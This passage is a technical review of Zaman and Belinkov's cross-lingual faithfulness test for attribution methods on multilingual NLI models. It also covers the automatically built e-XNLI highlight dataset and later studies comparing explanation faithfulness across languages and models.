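Since nobody knows which of two real explanations is more faithful, Chan and colleagues compare an explanation from an attribution method, such as LIME or Integrated Gradients, with one made of random scores. On film reviews and news articles, comprehensiveness and sufficiency had higher diagnosticity than the four other measures they tried. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) adopts the same approach. However, telling a real method from random scores is easier than ranking two real methods, so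 the diagnosticity result is compatible with the near-ties in Zaman and Belinkov's table. Chan and colleagues also show a film review for which sufficiency ranks LIME last of four methods while another deletion-based measure ranks it first.

### Why perturbation methods score low across languages

Zaman and Belinkov also claim that erasure-based tests unjustifiably favour perturbation methods. This is plausible, since Occlusion, Shapley Value Sampling and LIME also compute their scores by perturbing the input. The results fit the claim better for explanations of the loss than for explanations of the top prediction. For the loss, each of the three methods ranks six places higher by comprehensiveness than by cross-lingual faithfulness; Shapley Value Sampling, for example, rises from eighth to second. For the top prediction, LIME rises from twelfth to eighth, but Shapley Value Sampling and Occlusion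 both fall. Even where methods rise, the comprehensiveness scores involved differ by less than the variation between seeds.

The cross-lingual test may instead be underrating these methods. LIME and Shapley Value Sampling use small random samples here (50 and 25) and draw new ones for each translation. Too few samples would make the two sets of scores disagree even if the method were faithful on average. In Bastings and colleagues' experiment, raising LIME's samples from 100 to 1,000 increased its success on BERT from 67% to 98% for a single artificial token in Wikipedia comments, and from 44% to 70% for an ordered pair of tokens in long film reviews. Even with 100 samples, LIME did better than the averaged gradient in almost every test, so its .042 here probably understates what it can do.

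Sampling noise cannot explain the low score of Occlusion, which is deterministic. Nor can it fully explain a large difference between the two models:

| Method | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley Value Sampling | .373 | .083 |
| Occlusion | .228 | .068 |
| LIME | .066 | .018 |

All three methods, including Occlusion, lose at least two-thirds of their score on XLM-R. All three replace words with padding, and perhaps XLM-R reacts more erratically to padding in the middle of a sentence. The choice of filler can matter. When Bastings and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for BERT on film reviews containing a single artificial token, the method found the token 28% of the time with padding as the baseline and 99% with BERT's mask token. Zaman and Belinkov used padding throughout, so a different filler might change their ranking.

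### Agreement with human highlights

A method scores well on plausibility if it ranks the words that people highlighted near the top. Zaman and Belinkov tested this on the English e-SNLI data with three BERT models trained on SNLI. They trained two themselves, using different seeds, and took the third from TextAttack, an open-source library.

Their measure is Mean Average Precision (MAP). At each highlighted word in a method's ranking, precision is the share of words up to and including that word that people highlighted. The mean of these precisions is the example's Average Precision, and MAP is the mean Average Precision over all examples. If people highlighted two words out of six and a method ranks them first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the Average Precision is .83. If it ranks them fifth and sixth, the precisions are 1/5 and 2/6, and the Average Precision is .27. Even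 the worst ranking scores above zero, so a MAP score should be compared with a baseline. Atanasova and colleagues found that random scores get a MAP of .297 on e-SNLI.

Saliency (with either aggregation) and Guided Backpropagation with L2 score highest at .653, followed by InputXGradient with L2 at .651 and Integrated Gradients with L2 at .633. Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling score .547 and .522, considerably better than their cross-lingual results would suggest. Activation with the mean scores .230, below the random baseline.

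Explaining the loss instead raises the top methods' scores by .002 and lowers those of Occlusion and Shapley Value Sampling by about .07 and .06. The usual loss has a minus sign, which should reverse the word rankings of methods with signed scores and make them agree with people less than random rankings do. The paper writes the loss as y log f(x), without the minus sign, and code that follows this formula would not reverse the rankings. This is consistent with the small drop for Integrated Gradients with the mean, from .473 to .465.

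### Are the best methods really different?

The paper's abstract says that different methods do best on plausibility and on faithfulness. This is strictly true in the tables, where InputXGradient with L2 scores highest on cross-lingual faithfulness and just behind Saliency on plausibility. But the plausibility gap is .002 for either output (.651 against .653, and .653 against .655), and Zaman and Belinkov do not report how much these scores vary between models.

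In nearly the same test, Atanasova and colleagues found a standard deviation of .003 to .004 between seeds for five BERT models on e-SNLI, so a gap of .002 is within the noise. They also found the reverse order, with InputXGradient with L2 scoring .624 and Saliency with L2 scoring .615. On their figures, the same method would lead on both plausibility and cross-lingual faithfulness.

The faithfulness and plausibility rankings in Zaman and Belinkov's paper are fairly similar. For explanations of the top prediction, their Spearman correlation is about .57 over all 13 variants and about .79 without the two Activation variants. One of these two, the embedding norm, ranks second on faithfulness but ninth on plausibility, so much of the disagreement comes from a method that could not explain the model's decision.

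Even if different methods clearly scored best on faithfulness and on plausibility, the difference would be hard to interpret, because the two tests use different models and data. Running the plausibility test on mBERT and XLM-R as well would have shown whether the choice of model affects how the methods rank.

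## The e-XNLI dataset and the paper's use in later research

Zaman and Belinkov generated highlights automatically for all 15 languages of XNLI and released them under the MIT licence as e-XNLI. Collecting human highlights for NLI in languages other than English would have meant paying people to mark thousands of sentence pairs in each language.

### From English scores to highlights

To build e-XNLI, Zaman and Belinkov first scored the words in XNLI's English pairs using Saliency with L2 aggregation, computed with respect to the loss of an mBERT model trained on MNLI. They chose this combination because it had matched human highlights best on e-SNLI. They highlighted every word that scored above .167, then used the word aligner to transfer the highlights to the other 14 languages.

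In the earlier example, "The train leaves at 8pm", "train" might score .30, "leaves" .20, "8pm" .50 and the other words .10 or less (these scores are invented). The English highlight would then be "train", "leaves" and "8pm", and the German one would be "Zug", "fährt", "20" and "Uhr". If the aligner missed the link between "8pm" and "Uhr", the German highlight would leave out "Uhr".

The cut-off of .167 gave the best agreement with human highlights on e-SNLI, but for a different model, the English BERT from TextAttack. It may not suit mBERT, because gradient sizes vary between models. Gradients of the loss are also smaller for pairs where a model gives the correct label a high probability, so a fixed cut-off would mark few words in those pairs and many in pairs that the model gets wrong. Rescaling the scores within each pair would reduce the problem, but the paper does not mention doing this.

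Saliency ignores whether a word makes a label more or less likely, so the highlights in e-XNLI can also include words that made the correct label less likely. A person asked to justify a label would instead mark words that support it.

Researchers cannot fairly use e-XNLI to rank attribution methods by plausibility. Saliency produced the dataset's reference explanations, so it would have an advantage over the other methods.

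### The automatic check

Zaman and Belinkov first checked the highlights by running Saliency again, this time separately in each language, and measuring how highly it ranked the highlighted words. The table shows the resulting MAP scores.

| Language | MAP | Language | MAP | Language | MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | Bulgarian | .701 | Hindi | .604 |
| Thai | .932 | Greek | .696 | Swahili | .580 |
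| Spanish | .766 | Russian | .686 | Urdu | .575 |
| French | .739 | Turkish | .665 | Vietnamese | .572 |
| German | .732 | Arabic | .663 | Chinese | .543 |

English scores 1 by construction. Its highlights are simply the words with the highest Saliency scores, so Saliency must rank them first.

The MAP scores for the other languages show whether Saliency gives high scores to the translations of the words it scored highly in English. This is similar to the cross-lingual faithfulness test, except that the English scores are reduced to a yes or a no. A high MAP is evidence that Saliency is consistent across languages and that the aligner works, but not that the highlighted words justify the label.

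Zaman and Belinkov conclude that the highlights are similarly plausible in most languages. This is hard to judge without knowing what result random scores would give. The e-SNLI baseline of .297 may not apply, because it depends on how many words the highlights contain.

Thai's MAP of .932 is far above the average of .66 for the other 13 translated languages, although Thai had the lowest cross-lingual faithfulness of the seven languages tested. Zaman and Belinkov do not comment on this.

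Word segmentation is a likely cause. Thai puts spaces only between longer phrases, so a program that splits text at spaces would treat each phrase as one word. A sentence pair might then contain only four "words". Each would match several English words, and the aligner would highlight it if any of those were highlighted. With three of the four highlighted, even the worst ranking has an Average Precision of .64, and with all four highlighted, every ranking scores 1. The same problem would lower Thai's cross-lingual faithfulness, because many English words would be tied with the score of a single Thai phrase.

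Chinese also lacks spaces between words, yet it has the lowest MAP in the table. The difference may come from mBERT's tokenizer, which separates every Chinese character before further processing but leaves Thai phrases whole. Anyone with the dataset could test this by counting the words in each language and the share that are highlighted. Until someone does, the Thai score is not good evidence that the Thai highlights are better than those in other languages.

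### The human check

For the second check, Zaman and Belinkov sampled 30 pairs (ten for each label) in each of four languages. Annotators corrected the automatic highlights, following the e-SNLI guidelines. In the results below, precision is the share of automatically highlighted words that the annotators kept. Recall is the share of words in the corrected highlights that had also been highlighted automatically, and F1 combines the two.

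| Language | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | .64 | .73 | .68 |
| English | .79 | .78 | .79 |
| Russian | .93 | .78 | .85 |
| Turkish | .77 | .71 | .74 |

The highlights are clearly better than arbitrary selections of words, but they contain many errors. In Arabic, the annotators removed more than a third of the highlighted words.

The scores are probably somewhat too high. The annotators were the two authors and a colleague of one of them, and they saw the automatic highlights before deciding what was right. Someone correcting an existing highlight may leave in a doubtful word that they would not have marked themselves. The paper reports no measure of agreement between annotators, so it is unclear how much the scores depend on who made the corrections.

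The Russian highlights have much higher precision than the English ones they were projected from (.93 against .79). Projection could have removed some mistakes, since Russian has no articles and a wrongly highlighted "the" would usually disappear. But the Russian annotator may also have been more lenient, or the sample may have been easier.

The human check also leaves out pairs that the model labelled incorrectly. mBERT mislabels nearly a fifth of the English pairs, and highlights based on the model's gradients are least likely to resemble human ones for these pairs. The check does not cover Thai or any of the five languages with the lowest MAP scores.

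Zaman and Belinkov advise caution in using the dataset because people examined only a small part of it. They warn in particular against using it to train self-explanatory models, which produce an explanation with each answer, because the explanations could be poor. Such a model would learn to imitate mBERT's Saliency scores, including any errors the aligner added.

### Highlights from native speakers

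*Are Multilingual Sentiment Models Equally Right for the Right Reasons?* (Jørgensen, Caccavale and colleagues, 2022) presented a much smaller dataset, made by people, in the same month that e-XNLI appeared at EMNLP. It contains 250 sentences from English film reviews, with Danish and Italian translations that the researchers corrected by hand. Native speakers marked the words that showed whether each review was positive or negative, and ranked up to five of them by importance.

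Two annotators worked on each language. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level), was .73 in English, .71 in Danish and .64 in Italian. To test whether the highlights were informative, Jørgensen and colleagues also had nine people guess the sentiment of 28 examples. They were right 82% of the time with the highlights and 70% without them.

These highlights are better suited to comparing languages. If an attribution method agrees less with the Danish highlights than with the English ones, the cause could be the model, the method or a real difference in how people marked the two languages, but not an alignment error. In e-XNLI, a low score in Urdu could easily be due to alignment errors.

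Jørgensen and colleagues used the dataset to test mBERT and XLM-R with LIME and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. XLM-R was always most accurate in English, even after training only on Danish or Italian, but its explanations did not match the English highlights correspondingly better. Average agreement across both models and all measures was similar in the three languages, at 59.5% for English, 59.3% for Italian and 57.5% for Danish.

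LIME also did better here than in Zaman and Belinkov's plausibility test, where it scored well below Shapley Value Sampling. Here it roughly matched SHAP, with slightly lower scores for matching the words people marked and slightly higher scores for matching how people ranked them. The tasks and measures differ, but Jørgensen and colleagues ran LIME with 500 altered copies of each input instead of 50, which fits the suspicion that too few copies lowered its scores in the earlier test.

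The human dataset cannot replace e-XNLI, however, because it covers a different task and the two have only English in common. Jørgensen and colleagues would have preferred a more varied set of languages but had professional annotators only for these three.

### A later comparison of multilingual and monolingual models

Zhao and Aletras (2024), in *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models*, cite Zaman and Belinkov and describe their cross-lingual faithfulness test, but do not use it. They wanted to know whether attribution methods are as faithful to a multilingual model as to a monolingual one. The test cannot make this comparison because it needs one model that can process both a sentence and its translation, and a French model cannot process the English version.

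Zhao and Aletras therefore used comprehensiveness and sufficiency. They compared mBERT with BERT models for single languages, and XLM-R with the equivalent RoBERTa models, on three tasks in each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi. Their five attribution methods included InputXGradient, Integrated Gradients and attention, the weights a model uses to combine information from different words. They divided every result by the score of random attributions, so a result of 1 is no better than random and a higher result is always better.

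The two families of models gave opposite results. In French, average comprehensiveness was higher for RoBERTa (1.51) than for XLM-R (1.06), but lower for BERT (1.06) than for mBERT (1.26). In Chinese, XLM-R scored 1.00, the same as random attributions. Most of these differences disappeared under "soft" versions of the two measures, which alter each token in proportion to its score instead of deleting some tokens and keeping the rest.

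Zhao and Aletras conclude that attributions become less faithful as multilingual models get larger relative to their monolingual counterparts. Their main evidence is that when they replaced XLM-R with its large version, which has about twice as many parameters, the average gap in sufficiency widened from −.100 to −.186, while the gap in comprehensiveness changed little. But size cannot explain the whole pattern, because mBERT is at least one and a half times as large as the monolingual BERT models and generally scored better. Scores also fell when they replaced the base version of English BERT with the large one, so any effect of size is not specific to multilingual models.

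Tokenizers, which split text into the units a model reads, may explain more. XLM-R's tokenizer breaks up 26.1% of English words, compared with 7.6% for RoBERTa's. Across six comparisons, the multilingual model's extra splitting correlated at −.91 with its relative comprehensiveness. Much of that correlation comes from the contrast between the BERT and RoBERTa families, and six points are too few to establish a general relationship.

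A direct experiment gives better evidence. Zhao and Aletras gave XLM-R the tokenizer of the French RoBERTa, adapted its embeddings to match and kept its other pretrained weights. This closed at least 60% of the gap in comprehensiveness between the two models for every attribution method:

| Model, tested on French | Attention | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 1.087 | 1.069 |
| XLM-R with the French tokenizer | 1.394 | 1.435 |
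| French RoBERTa | 1.573 | 1.667 |

The experiment covers one language and changes the embeddings along with the tokenizer, but it suggests another possible reason why Occlusion, LIME and Shapley Value Sampling scored so much lower on XLM-R than on mBERT in Zaman and Belinkov's test. If XLM-R splits a word into several pieces in one language but not in the other, a method may spread the word's importance differently in the two versions.

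### Related work that does not cite the paper

The paper appears to have had little influence on some closely related research. A survey of the field and two studies from 2026 address overlapping questions without citing it.

*Explainability and Interpretability of Multilingual Large Language Models*, a survey by Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen (2025), draws on 226 papers. It includes Zhao and Aletras's comparison and lists Jørgensen and colleagues' corpus as a dataset for evaluating explanations. Resck and colleagues conclude that most researchers apply existing methods to multilingual models instead of developing new ones, and that measures for judging explanations are often not designed for such models. Cross-lingual faithfulness is a measure designed for multilingual models.

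Resck and colleagues may have missed the paper because they searched titles and abstracts for terms related to explainability, large language models and multilinguality, and Zaman and Belinkov's title and abstract never mention language models. Resck and colleagues also describe their survey as representative, not exhaustive.

The first of the 2026 studies examines what happens when a model explains its decision in a different language from the input. This is common in practice, for example when a company handles messages in Hindi but its analysts read English. In *Lost in Interpretation*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B inputs in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. Each model chose a label, copied words from the input as evidence for it, and wrote an explanation in either the input language or English. The copied words stayed in the input language either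 way, so the researchers could mask them and see whether the label changed. They call the share of labels that change "comprehensiveness".

On e-SNLI, Qwen gave these results:

| Input | Language of explanation | Comprehensiveness | Agreement with human evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Hindi | .719 | .417 |
| Hindi | English | .461 | .467 |
| Bengali | Bengali | .488 | .375 |
| Bengali | English | .419 | .507 |

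Asking for an English explanation usually increased the evidence's agreement with human evidence but made the label depend on it less. Accuracy changed by less than .01, so the models were not simply understanding the inputs worse. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much the label depends on the evidence, fell in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. Agreement with human evidence rose in 16 combinations and fell in the other eight, including Hindi with Llama and Chinese with Qwen.

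The conclusion that English explanations are less faithful depends on how sufficiency is interpreted. Banerjee and colleagues define sufficiency as the share of labels that stay the same when the model sees only the evidence. It rose in all 24 combinations, which would normally count as an improvement. They argue that when sufficiency rises but comprehensiveness falls, this suggests the evidence would justify the label but the model does not need it. This interpretation is reasonable, but both measures use incomplete inputs, so the objection about out-of-distribution inputs still applies.

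The study also shows that researchers still lack human highlights for multilingual NLI. Banerjee and colleagues translated the written explanations in e-SNLI and searched the translated inputs for exact matches to their words. They found matches for only 58% of the words in Hindi and 52% in Bengali. e-XNLI has highlights in Hindi, Arabic and Chinese but not Bengali, and they could not have served as evidence of human judgement because a model produced them.

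The second 2026 study, *ICE*, compares each explanation with 50 random selections of words and reports how often the explanation wins. Chance would produce a win rate of 50%. The result can depend heavily on how the researcher removes the remaining words. For attention in Llama 3.2 on English e-SNLI, the win rate was 86.4% when the test deleted them but 42.6% when it replaced them with words from other examples.

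*ICE* also includes an experiment that supports Zaman and Belinkov's decision to compare translations. Its main multilingual results use a different sentiment dataset for each language, so a difference between French and German could come from the texts instead of the languages. As a control, the researchers translated 200 English film-review sentences into both languages and tested GPT-2 again. The win rate rose from 15.8% to 37.6% in French and fell from 52.4% to 34.1% in German, reversing their order. *ICE* therefore treats faithfulness as a product of the combination of model, language, dataset and method of removing words, and does not rank languages. XNLI avoids differences in content because it contains the same pairs in every language, although translation quality can still vary.

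On e-SNLI, the study found almost no correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with human highlights (absolute value below .04 for each of three models). This is consistent with Zaman and Belinkov's results, where the rankings of methods by faithfulness and plausibility were fairly similar, because a method can do well on both measures on average even if its most plausible explanations are not its most faithful ones.

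*ICE* does not cite the 2022 paper, but it does cite a later paper that Kerem Zaman wrote with Shashank Srivastava, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (EMNLP 2025), which evaluates measures of faithfulness. *ICE* cites it for the finding that no single measure works across all tasks. If that finding holds, success on NLI would not be enough to recommend cross-lingual faithfulness for other tasks.
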